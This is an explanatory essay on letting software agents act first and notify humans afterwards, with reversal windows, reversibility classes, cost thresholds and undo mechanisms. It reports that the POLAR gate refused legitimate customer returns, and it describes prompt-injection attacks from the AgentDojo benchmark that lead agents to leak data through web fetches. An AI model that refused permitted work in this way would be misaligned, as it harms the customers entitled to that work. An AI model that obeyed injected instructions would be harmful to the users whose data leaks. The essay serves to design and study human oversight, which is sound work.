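# Agents that act first and notify afterwards: reversal windows in incident response and patching

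## What acting first and notifying afterwards means

In execute-then-notify, a software agent acts without asking, then tells the people responsible for its work, who have a limited time, called the reversal window, to undo the action with known consequences. This makes sense where waiting for permission may do more harm than an occasional mistake, such as when an intruder is copying files or a payment service has stopped responding. An agent here is any program that chooses an action and carries it out on other systems without a person starting each step. It may run on fixed rules, a classifier trained on past cases, or a language model.

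Suppose at 02:00 an agent detects activity on an employee's laptop that looks like an attacker harvesting passwords. The agent cuts the laptop off from the company network, a step security teams call containment, and then alerts the on-call analyst, who can reconnect it. Microsoft's device isolation is a commercial example of containment.

The agent acts at 02:00, and the notification reaches the analyst's phone at 02:01. At 02:10 the analyst acknowledges the alert by pressing a key to confirm that somebody has seen it. At 02:25, after looking at the evidence, the analyst decides that the "attacker" was a backup program, and the reversal follows at 02:26. If the analyst had done nothing, the sequence would have ended when the window closed at 06:00.

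The four-hour window starts when the agent acts, not when the analyst acknowledges the notification, so an analyst who sleeps until 05:45 has fifteen minutes left. Acknowledging the notification only shows that a human is awake; it doesn't decide whether the laptop stays disconnected. In this case, one employee, who was probably in bed, lost network access for 26 minutes. The same action on a computer at a hospital's admissions desk would be much more disruptive.

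The suspected break-in is an incident, which operations staff define as an event that disrupts or threatens a service and needs a response. Execute-then-notify also suits patching, which is more routine. A patch is a change to software that repairs a fault or closes a security hole. Because a patch can introduce new faults, staff want to be able to do a rollback, which returns the software or its configuration to an earlier version. They may also use a staged rollout, in which the patch goes to, say, twenty machines, then two hundred, then the rest, with a check between groups. Under execute-then-notify, an agent doing a staged rollout patches the first twenty machines and then tells the engineer on duty. If the patch is faulty, the engineer has to roll back only those twenty machines rather than several thousand.

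### Four arrangements and a scale from 1978

Acting first and notifying afterwards is one of several options. Under approval-first, the agent proposes an action and waits until a human agrees. Under delayed execution, it announces the action and carries it out after a set time unless a human objects. It can also act and log the action without notifying anyone.

Engineers have had a vocabulary for these differences since Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. Their subject was underwater robots under remote control. Most later writers use a shortened list, and the four arrangements sit next to one another on it:

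| Arrangement | The laptop at 02:00 | If nobody ever answers | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-first | Stays connected while the agent asks | Stays connected | 5 |
| Delayed execution | Stays connected while a countdown runs | Goes offline when the countdown ends | 6 |
| Execute-then-notify | Goes offline at once; the analyst gets an alert | Depends on a rule chosen beforehand | 7 |
| Log entry only | Goes offline at once; a log gets a new line | Stays offline until somebody wonders why | 8 |

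The wording of level 6 has changed. In the original three-page table, excerpted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the shortened list, the human gets "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". A designer could use the shortened wording to justify a five-second countdown, but hardly the original.

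At level 7 in the shortened list, the computer acts and "then necessarily informs the human". The word "necessarily" separates it from level 8, where the human finds out only by asking. A log entry belongs at level 8 because reading a log is a way of asking. At level 9, the computer informs the human only if it decides to. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), describes a case of level 9 patching on his own computer. While he was answering urgent email, the computer stopped showing what he typed and gave no message or explanation. He moved to another machine, and about ten minutes later noticed that his words had appeared on the first one, where several programs had updated themselves.

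Level 7 does not include a way to undo the action, though. Inagaki's example is a type of emergency braking in cars: the system brakes without warning and displays a message saying so once the car has stopped. The driver knows what happened but has nothing to reverse. Execute-then-notify is therefore level 7 plus a way to undo the action. Johnson and colleagues list the functions from which Sheridan and Verplank built their levels (requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving, starting, telling) and note that level 6 implies a stop function that the table leaves out. The list has no undo function either.

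Johnson and colleagues dispute that the levels form an order at all, so level 7 need not mean less human control than level 6. Reversal windows give a good reason to agree with them. Inagaki's example of level 6 is the Airbus A350. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure, the aircraft's computer warns the pilots and counts down from ten. Unless they cancel the warning or take manual control, it steers sideways, away from traffic on the route below, and starts an emergency descent. The pilots have about ten seconds to object, while the analyst with the laptop, one level higher, has four hours and arguably more say.

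A countdown also delays the action. Inagaki points out that a veto period cannot work if a delay of two or three seconds would put the situation beyond rescue. For such cases, he and his co-workers added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and does it without waiting. In Japanese train protection, for example, the alarm and the emergency brake come on together when a train is about to run past a stop signal. The announcement is meant to keep the human from being baffled by what the machine does next, not to invite an objection.

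The levels apply to single actions, not to whole systems. The title of the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". The same agent may disconnect a laptop at level 7 but ask before erasing it, at level 5. The scale also doesn't specify which level to choose. In a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (O'Reilly's online edition), Sheridan notes that critics faulted the levels for giving no guidance on system design, and replies that the original paper was never meant to give any.

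### How an action becomes permanent

A window that closes at 06:00 is worth something only if the action stays reversible until 06:00. It may not.

The means of undoing an action can expire first. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a way to coordinate several agents working on the same systems. Every tool in that design has one part that saves whatever a reversal will need just before the action, a second that performs the action, and a third that restores the earlier state on demand. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool stores a copy of its structure and rows. This is prior-state capture, and it works for as long as the copy exists. The framework clears the copy when the agent's session commits, meaning the agent declares its work final, and the reversal script then has nothing to restore from.

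A reversible action can also become permanent because of a later, destructive step. Suppose an agent moves a suspicious file into quarantine, a protected folder from which a human can restore it, and seven days later a cleanup job empties the folder. Whoever approved the agent's action may never have heard of the cleanup job, which runs on its own schedule. Similarly, a script might wipe and reinstall any laptop that has been isolated for an hour. An analyst could still reconnect the laptop after that, but its data would be gone.

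The time limit for reversal is hardest to set when other people build on the result. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which classifies agents' actions by how far someone can reverse them, tested a small database in which an agent had created a table. If somebody else adds a row before the reversal, deleting the table returns the database to its state before the agent acted, but also destroys the new row. A check that only compares the database before the agent's action and after the reversal will report a flawless recovery, even though that later work has been lost.

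For exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi also require that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. *L3M* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, has a separate category for cases where the software can restore the agent's own state but outside parties may already have seen the effect. Elapsed time doesn't show whether they have, since a published security notice may have a thousand readers in its first minute or none for hours.

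### When nobody answers

An agent that messages someone at 02:00 may get no reply. Without a reply, an approval-first agent doesn't act, while an agent using delayed execution goes ahead once the delay ends. Under execute-then-notify, the action has already happened, so somebody has to decide in advance whether it stands or is reversed if nobody replies.

When the window closes at 06:00, the action can stand, leaving the laptop off the network until someone takes up the matter. That rule is safer if the attack was real, but if it was a false alarm, the employee may still be offline for a nine o'clock meeting. The reconnect button can remain available after the window closes, but there is no longer any assurance that pressing it will work as easily as everyone expected.

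The action can lapse by itself. The isolation expires at 06:00, and the laptop rejoins the network automatically. A false alarm then isolates the laptop for four hours at most. But a real intruder also regains access to the laptop after four hours, and one who knows about the expiry only has to wait. Lapsing suits actions whose reversal needs little judgment. Few engineers would want a patch to uninstall itself from three thousand machines because an engineer couldn't be reached.

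Alternatively, the alert can escalate, first to a second analyst and then to a manager. This gives more chances of an answer, but it leaves open whether the action on the laptop will stand in the meantime. If the last person on the list is asleep too, the action still has to stand or lapse, so escalation can't replace that choice. And if acknowledging the alert stops the escalation, an analyst who acknowledges it and falls back asleep leaves it unanswered without anyone else noticing.

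### Judging results instead of proposals

*GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes running a language-model agent's action first and then having a human judge the outcome, an approach it calls "post-facto validation". The paper notes that people now check a model's code or proposed action before it runs, and that code is notoriously difficult to understand. The danger of acting first is an unwanted outcome. In the paper's running example, an assistant with access to a user's mailbox is supposed to write to the user's boss but sends a sensitive email to the wrong person.

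GoEx, software that sits between the model and the services it uses, supports both undo and damage confinement. For actions on web services, it first looks for a matching reversal in a stored table. If the table has none, GoEx asks the language model to write one, then records whether it worked. Its designers admit that this guarantees nothing, but they aim for the model to be wrong at most once for each kind of call. Developers who need more assurance can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions it lists.

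GoEx has two modes for database changes, which differ in what happens if the user does nothing. In the first, the change takes effect at once and the model supplies a command to reverse it, so a user who does nothing has accepted the change. In the second, GoEx holds the database transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the user can reverse the change, but it slows performance and may make other users wait. The second mode is closer to approval-first than to execute-then-notify, because the user sees the result early but the change becomes final only when they commit it.

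Damage confinement limits what an agent can access, to contain the harm from actions that can't be undone. Patil and colleagues give the example of an email, which can't be recalled after some time. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but still deny the agent access to their bank account. GoEx confines damage rather crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and handing over the credentials for that service alone. A request to send a Slack message therefore gives the agent access only to Slack. This would not have prevented the misdirected email, because the assistant needed access to the mailbox to do its job. Patil and colleagues' remedy for that case is to let the agent read mail but not send it, which is safe but prevents it from completing the task.

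The paper argues that judging results is easier than judging proposals "in many cases", but it doesn't test the claim. It describes the software and reports no user study or experiment in which people judged the same actions before and after execution. It acknowledges that its advocacy is "somewhat philosophical". It says that tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than checking the recipe, whereas for an audit report one might prefer to check how the auditors worked.

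The laptop is closer to the audit report. At 02:25 the analyst sees only that the machine is off the network, which looks the same whether the agent stopped a thief or a backup program. To tell which, the analyst has to go back to the evidence the agent acted on, which an approval request would have shown at 02:00. Acting first gained 25 minutes of protection if the threat was real, but it did not make the judgment any easier. A bad patch is more like the cake, at least when it crashes the first twenty machines.

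## Deciding which actions an agent may take before asking

Before an incident, someone has to decide that the agent may disconnect a laptop without asking but may not erase one. It helps to ask whether a human can undo the action, and whether waiting for permission would do more harm than an occasional mistake. An action may pass the first test but fail the second. An engineer can switch a payment server back on in a minute, but the shop still loses sales while it is off.

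### Whether anyone can undo it

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. Only one class, R1, has the policy "Act, then notify".

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Reading a log | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen altered | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
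| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a fee | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes all changes to access, credentials and availability | Disabling an account | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a customer | Never act alone |

A human can still authorise an R4 action. The policy only stops the agent from taking it on its own initiative.

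R1 requires exact restoration. Besides the absence of outside observers, this depends on a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. The agent must also already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. For example, an audit log may show that a setting used to be "on", but the agent may still lack the authority to turn it on again.

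Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a looser standard. They sort actions into four classes and count an action as reversible if an exact inverse exists. Creating a file qualifies because deleting the file undoes it, regardless of whether the agent has permission to delete it or anyone has read it in the meantime. They class a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 if it went to an outsider. The schemes differ partly because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds halfway through a task, where the agent only has to reach a result the user will accept. A reversal window offers a stronger guarantee, so the stricter standard fits it better.

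Waghmare and Sufi classify each call rather than each tool, because the same database tool can read a table or delete it. Their rules look at what the agent asks the tool to do. A call's worst effect sets its class, and any call that matches no rule goes into R4. They warn against shortcuts such as treating every database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for a read, as harmless, because such a command can call a function that changes data. The classification also assumes that the tool works as requested, so it doesn't protect against a buggy script.

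### How far to trust the labels

Few tools qualify for R1. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language-model agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, about 15% are R1 and 57% are R4. These are draft labels, prepared with AI assistance. The counts also don't show how often agents use each tool, so R1 tools could account for far more than 15% of the changes an agent makes.

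Even 31 tools may be too many to place in R1, the class that allows an agent to act first. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including every R1 and R2 tool, and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The R1 labels were the least stable. He kept only one of the 31 and moved 15 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

The review doesn't establish which labels are right, though. Sufi is a coauthor, so he isn't an independent judge, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Some of the proposals contained plain errors. For example, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect, missing an option that writes the results to a file. Other disagreements come from the definitions, which don't make clear whether an outsider has seen a change when editing a shared document automatically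 sends its followers a message. The draft labels don't count such notifications, but a stricter reviewer would, and would assign a higher class. An operator who adopts the classes has to decide whether to count them before trusting any label.

Tool developers already supply hints, so operators are tempted to skip the labelling. Under the protocol, a developer can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison, and the classes differed from the draft labels for 118 of them. Based on the hints, 18 tools fell in R1, but only seven of those were also R1 in the draft labels, and four were R4. An agent relying on the hints would act first with those four tools and then notify someone who could do nothing about it. The hints also don't describe how to reverse an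 action, and according to the protocol they are only as trustworthy as whoever wrote them.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested a gate based on the classes. A gate is software that holds a call until a human approves it. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, from two public benchmarks: AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have held that action for approval in all 29, while a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have caught it in 18.

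All eleven extra catches depend on the gate treating any web fetch as a possible leak once the agent has read data in the session. A page request can carry data out in its address. When the gate counted web fetches as ordinary reads, it also caught 18. So the gain came from watching for leaks, not from sorting actions by how easily someone can undo them.

The gate also didn't reduce approval requests. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Simulating a saved copy before eligible file edits, which moved more actions into R1, lowered the number by only one. Few requests can be avoided in customer service, because most of the work changes bookings and orders that belong to somebody else. Incident response involves different actions, and the replay doesn't show how many requests the classes would avoid there. The paper's separate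 experiments with files, Git and a database address whether a promised reversal works, not how often an agent may act without asking.

### A score in place of classes

A class boundary treats a cancellation that costs one dollar the same as one that costs hundreds. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead. For each tool, a human writes down how to undo its effect and assigns a weight *w* for confidence in that entry. An exact inverse scores *w*. An inverse that works only under a stated condition scores *w* if the condition holds at that moment and zero if it doesn't. A compensating action scores

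*w* × (1 − *L*),

where *L* stands for what the compensation leaves behind, such as a fee. A compensation with a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 would score 0.855. Actions that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score zero.

A plan gets the score of its least reversible step, so a single irreversible step gives the whole plan a score of zero. The version of POLAR that Kang and colleagues tested refuses any call that scores below 0.80. The 979 plans that passed had only four different scores, and about a third of these plans were compensations scoring 0.81 or 0.855. Waghmare and Sufi would have put such actions in R2 and asked a human before taking them, unless a budget covered them.

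Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench with six language models, each working as an airline, retail and telecom agent. The average task reward, which measures whether the agent did what the task required, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. POLAR did badly on the retail tasks, where the reward for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls it blocked most often for that model were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request.

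It's also unclear whether the scoring caused the gains. In a separate test on the airline tasks, one model gained 0.080 with all the scoring rules in place and 0.087 when only exact inverses were allowed. The airline tools had no exact inverses on file, so the second setting refused nearly every change. On that evidence, a program that refused every change would have done as well as one that looked for ways to reverse them. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that reward doesn't measure prevented harm. They built a version that asks the user instead of refusing, which would be more useful to an operator choosing between asking and acting, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

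The retail failures show a limit of testing only whether an action can be reversed. A return is hard to reverse once the refund has gone out, but it is usually the right action.

### What waiting costs

Deciding whether an agent may act before asking requires comparing the harm from a wrong action with the harm from delay. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* makes this comparison for a case with much lower stakes. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar or do nothing, and the user might or might not want the calendar, so there were four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a value, weighted it by its probability and compared the averages for acting and not acting. The two averages are equal at one probability, and the program should act when its estimate is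 above that threshold.

The same reasoning works for an agent choosing between acting first and asking first. Let *p* be the probability that its diagnosis is right. Let *D* be the harm that acting at once avoids, compared with waiting for an answer, if the diagnosis is right. Let *F* be the harm that a wrong action causes until someone reverses it. Acting first then gains *D* with probability *p* and loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*. It is better on average when

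*pD* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently, when *p* > *F*/(*D* + *F*).

Suppose the agent suspects that an intruder is using an employee's laptop, and that waiting for the analyst would allow $50,000 of damage. If the agent is wrong, isolating the laptop costs ten hours of the employee's work at $200 an hour, so *F* is $2,000. The threshold is 2,000/52,000, or about 4%, so the agent should isolate the laptop even if it would be wrong nine times out of ten.

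Suppose the agent has the same suspicion about the server that processes a retailer's payments, and wrongly isolating it would cost $500,000 before anyone reconnected it. The threshold becomes 500,000/550,000, or about 91%. An agent that is 60% sure would gain $29,200 on average by isolating the laptop and lose $170,000 by isolating the server. These figures are invented, but they show why different machines need different confidence thresholds.

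Both *D* and *F* depend on time. If the analyst is at their desk and will answer within two minutes, waiting might allow only $1,000 of damage, and the laptop's threshold rises to 67%. An agent may therefore reasonably act first at night and ask first during the day. *F* grows until the mistake is reversed. If a wrongly isolated laptop stays offline for a 60-hour weekend that its owner had planned to work through, *F* is $12,000 and the threshold is 19% instead of 4%. A slow reversal therefore weakens the case for acting first, even if it works perfectly.

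The threshold also depends on how much the agent does. When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. The agent could block the one outside address that looks suspicious instead of isolating the payment server. That might prevent only $40,000 of damage rather than $50,000, but if a wrong block costs $5,000, the threshold falls from 91% to 11%. Choosing a smaller action can therefore do more to justify acting first than improving the detector.

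The value of *p* is easy to get wrong. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If one event in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 events it flags 99 attacks and 999 harmless ones. The probability that an alert is right is 99/1,098, or about 9%, even though the detector classifies 99% of all events correctly. That probability is high enough for isolating the laptop but far too low for the server. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, include the prior probability (here, one in a thousand) in their own expected-value test, along with the costs and the rates of misses and false alarms.

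Comparing asking first with acting first requires error rates for the human as well as for the automation. The simple formula for *p* assumes that an analyst who is asked will answer correctly. But a tired analyst may refuse to isolate a laptop that an intruder is using, or approve isolating one that is harmless. Either error makes asking less valuable and so strengthens the case for acting first.

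Horvitz treats asking as an action with its own cost, which gives two probability thresholds. Below the lower one the program does nothing, between the two it asks, and above the upper one it acts. Suppose a needless question costs $50 of an analyst's time, and a useful one prevents the $100,000 of damage that ignoring the signal would cause. Asking is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 0.05%. For the payment server, an agent using these figures would ask when the probability is between 0.05% and 91%.

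### When one detector triggers many actions

The reasoning so far treats the risk of each action as separate. In April 2025, administrators at many organisations found that an automatic check for stolen credentials in Microsoft Entra ID, which handles sign-in for companies, had locked users out of their accounts. The check was not a language-model agent. According to Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025), the company discovered that it was wrongly logging some of the tokens that keep users signed in and cancelled those tokens as a precaution. The cancellation mistakenly generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

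A protective step had set off a second protective system. The alerts supposedly concerned leaked credentials, but the lockouts affected even people who signed in without passwords. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes one case first-hand. The audit log showed that at 05:01 UTC on 19 April, a component the writer had never encountered had forced him to sign in again. The component had only appeared in his organisation's system at 05:00:42. According to the statement Petri quotes, Microsoft began sending the false alerts the next day, so the published timeline may be incomplete.

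A burst of alerts makes the cost comparison fail because it changes both *p* and *F*. A shared cause alone would not make it fail. If a thousand alerts each have a 9% chance of being right, the expected number of real attacks is 90, whether or not the alerts are linked.

A burst of alerts is evidence about whether the detector is working. Suppose a faulty update makes it flag a thousand laptops at once about once a year, and a real outbreak does so once every twenty years. A burst that size then has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being real, however accurate the detector is on single alerts.

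The harm also grows faster than the number of laptops. One analyst who needs ten minutes to check and reconnect each laptop would take 167 hours to reconnect a thousand. The average laptop would wait 83 hours, so at $200 an hour *F* rises from $2,000 to about $16,700, and the threshold rises from 4% to 25%. An action that was easily worthwhile for one laptop is no longer so for a thousand, even before counting the added harm of having a thousand employees offline at once, which would more or less shut the firm down. Reconnecting everything in bulk would be quicker, but it could let a real intruder back in. Petri advised administrators to check the time of each alert and clear only the accounts that this fault had affected.

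A fast-spreading attack also produces a burst of alerts, and *D* is then far larger than for a single laptop, so a burst still calls for a response. A human should check the detector before the agent goes any further, and the limit on how many actions an agent may have open at once is there to make sure that happens.

### Why the tests disagree about access

Isolating the laptop at 02:00 easily passes the cost comparison, but under the five classes the agent should have asked first. Isolation removes network access, and Waghmare and Sufi put every change to access, credentials or availability in R3. The same goes for disabling an account that an intruder seems to be using, which Microsoft's security software does automatically before an analyst looks at the case.

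The classes measure what it takes to restore the earlier state, not what happens while the agent waits. Stolen files can't be recalled any more than a sent email can, but the classes apply only to the agent's own calls, so a theft that continues while an analyst sleeps has no class. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend the classes to replace a judgment of severity. Still, an operator who enforced the R3 policy during a break-in would keep the account available but leave everything the intruder could reach through it exposed.

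R3 also combines two different ideas, as Waghmare and Sufi concede. Some actions are in R3 because recovery needs a human or an outside process, and others because of a blanket rule about access and availability. An agent that can disable an account can often enable it again in the same console, and recording the earlier state takes one word. Even where the agent needs a human to undo an action, that is a weak objection to acting first under execute-then-notify, which relies on a human to order the reversal anyway.

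However, there is a good argument for the blanket rule. Re-enabling an account reverses the change in the database but doesn't recover the time its owner lost. If a nurse can't open a patient's record at 03:00, being able to open it at 03:30 doesn't help the patient.

The cost comparison includes the nurse's half hour only if somebody adds it. The company that sets *D* and *F* may value its own files carefully and forget the people its agent locks out. It also has to guess the damage from waiting, and few firms could say whether $5,000 or $50,000 is closer. The laptop's threshold is 29% at the lower figure and 4% at the higher one. Averages also hide rare disasters. An attacker who learns what triggers a lockout can deliberately make the agent lock out the company's staff.

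Uncertain cases like these are better settled account by account than by choosing one test over the other. Waghmare and Sufi allow for this by letting an operator lower the class of any action that doesn't disclose information, provided the reason is on record. To justify doing so for an access change, the operator would need to name the accounts covered, show from a timed trial how quickly the analyst on duty can restore them, and cap the number the agent may disable. Having a saved copy of a file isn't a sufficient reason. An exception for an ordinary employee's laptop could meet those terms, but one for a hospital's admissions desk probably couldn't. The paper's experiments didn't include revoking access, so the operator would have to base the exception on its own trials.

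### Choosing an arrangement

A sensible first test is whether the action can be reversed, because an irreversible action leaves no reversal window to offer. Such an action can still be justified if waiting would do more harm, as with emergency braking, but a human notified afterwards can't undo it. For a reversible action, the second test is whether acting first is likely to do less harm than waiting for approval. The table applies both tests to some typical actions. The classes follow the criteria of Waghmare and Sufi, and the judgments about harm are illustrative.

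| Action | Can a human undo it? | What does waiting cost? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading security logs | Nothing to undo (R0) | Time | Act and log |
| Correcting a private file after saving a copy | Yes (R1) | Usually little | Execute-then-notify |
| Renting extra servers during a surge | Partly; the rent is gone (R2) | Slow or failed service | Execute-then-notify within a set budget |
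| Isolating one employee's laptop | Yes, except for lost time (R3) | A lot at night, little when an analyst is at hand | Execute-then-notify at night under a recorded exception; otherwise approval-first |
| Disabling an account unused for a year | Yes (R3) | Almost nothing | Delayed execution |
| Isolating a payment server | Yes, except for lost sales (R3) | A lot, but a mistake costs more | Approval-first unless confidence is above about 91% |
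| Disabling hundreds of accounts after one burst of alerts | Yes, but slowly (R3) | Unknown until someone checks the detector | Approval-first beyond a fixed number |
| Emailing customers about a break-in | No (R4) | Depends on what customers could do with the warning | Approval-first |
| Erasing a laptop with no full backup | No (R4) | Little once the laptop is offline | Approval-first |

The laptop appears twice because isolating it affects how urgently it needs to be erased. While an intruder is active, waiting to erase it could be harmful. Once the agent has isolated it, the intruder can no longer use it to reach the rest of the network, so waiting adds almost no risk. Isolation is reversible, so the agent can do it first and give the analyst time to decide whether to erase the machine, which can't be undone.

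## Building a reversal that works

Most of the work of undoing an action has to happen before or during it. By the time the analyst decides at 02:25 that the agent was wrong, it is too late to save the old settings or hold back an email.

### Saving the earlier state

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an operator who wants to treat an action as restorable from a saved copy must declare what the agent will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will last. For the laptop's four-hour window, the copy would have to last beyond 06:00 by at least the time a restoration takes. The agent must also confirm that the copy exists before it acts. When the agent could not save copies of four test files, the edit counted as irreversible and did not go ahead.

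A saved copy can be incomplete. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five ways for an agent to damage a working folder and ran 15 trials of each recovery method. The restore and reset commands in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, each left a median of 73 differences from the original folder, and the interrupted task couldn't resume in any trial. Git restores only the files it has been told to track, so it left behind untracked files that the failed steps had created. Following the reset with a command that deletes untracked files brought the median to zero, but three trials still failed because Git hadn't restored the file permissions. That command is also risky in a shared folder because it deletes colleagues' new files along with the agent's.

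Chen and colleagues' runtime, Cordon, keeps a snapshot and a list of the agent's changes, and it recovered in all 15 trials. But when it runs commands, its snapshots skip some busy folders, including the one where Git stores its history, so an operator should check whether damage there can be reversed.

Waghmare and Sufi found gaps in undo methods that usually work. In Git, a commit records a set of changes, and a soft reset undoes the latest commit without changing the files. After an ordinary commit, this restored everything they measured. After a commit that completed a merge, which joins two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was under way. The next commit would then lose its link to the second line of work. In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a newly created table restored the original state unless the table numbered its rows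 automatically, in which case an empty internal table remained.

The same action can also be reversible on one machine but not another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The setups differed in more than the browser, so the test doesn't show that Safari was the cause. Still, the result gives operators a reason to try each reversal on the systems they run.

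### Recording how to undo each step

Many actions are reversed by making another call rather than by restoring a file, and that call often needs information that is available only once the first call runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and needs the airline's confirmation reference to cancel it. Similarly, deleting a firewall rule may require the identifier that the firewall assigned when the agent created the rule.

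RAC writes an entry marked "pending" to a log before each tool call and adds the result afterwards. If the agent crashes in between, the pending entry shows that a call may have gone out.

The order of the inverses matters too. Suppose an agent moves customers' traffic to a standby server and then shuts down the main one. The reversal has to start the main server before moving the traffic back, or customers will reach a machine that is off. For this reason, RAC works backwards through its log, and STRATUS, an agent that repairs failed cloud services, keeps its inverses in a stack.

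This method goes back to sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for database work that would otherwise hold a transaction open for hours and keep other users waiting. A saga splits the work into short transactions that take effect one by one, each paired with a compensating operation. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensating operations for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

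The drawback is that other people can see and use the results of the early steps before the saga ends. Compensation also doesn't erase the original action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that compensation is a separate operation, which needs its own permission and can fail.

Some operations destroy the information needed to reverse them, so the agent should use a reversible substitute. It can move a file instead of deleting it, disable an account instead of removing it, or stop a server instead of discarding its disk. Similarly, when an agent deletes a file, Cordon automatically marks it as deleted in the agent's view of the folder but leaves the real file in place until the task is complete.

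These substitutes have drawbacks. Moved files take up space, and moving one back can do damage if another program has since created a file under the old name.

### Holding messages until the task is accepted

An agent can draft an email during a task and send it only after a person or a check has accepted the work. Cordon puts outgoing messages in an outbox, which records each one's destination, contents and approval status.

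*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design. In 500 trials, a task failed or the system abandoned it, so a prepared email should not have gone out. The paper's runtime, also called Atomix, sent none of the emails. A saga-style design that relied on compensation sent 400, and an agent without protection sent all 500. In a second set of trials, where sending was correct, every design delivered all 500 emails, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking everything. Two rival designs matched Atomix's results after the researchers wrote email-specific code for them. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email in Atomix, it sent 300 of the 500.

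When an agent holds a message in the outbox, it makes an exception to acting first. This is usually sensible for an announcement to customers, but the 02:01 alert has to skip the outbox because the analyst can't accept or reverse the task without knowing about it. An agent also can't get a reply to a message it hasn't sent, so holding suits messages at the end of a task better than questions in the middle.

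### Keeping the way back open

A reversal can fail because it depends on something the action changed. An agent might disable the administrator account an analyst needs to re-enable accounts, or block the address from which staff manage the firewall. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 had this problem on a large scale, because it crashed Windows computers, which then couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction.

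The analyst therefore needs an account that the agent can't disable and a route that doesn't pass through the affected system. For a firewall, the route could be a separate management connection. Alternatively, a timer on the device could reload the old rules unless somebody confirms the new ones. The saved copy should also be kept somewhere the action can't reach, not on a disk that the agent is about to erase.

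The permission needed for a reversal can expire during the window. Zhu and colleagues model some outside services as checking permission when they accept a request and others as checking when they carry it out. With the second kind, a reversal requested just before the permission expires may still fail. The operator should therefore make the permission last longer than the window but keep its scope narrow, because an intruder who obtained a general-purpose reversal account could reconnect every laptop the agent had isolated.

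### Checking for later work

Later work is at risk even with a complete copy and a working account. Waghmare and Sufi compared three recovery methods on four small text files. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved text, the agent's version and the current text to separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. All four files gave the same results:

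| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

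Where a method leaves the file alone, the agent's mistake is still there and a human has to sort it out.

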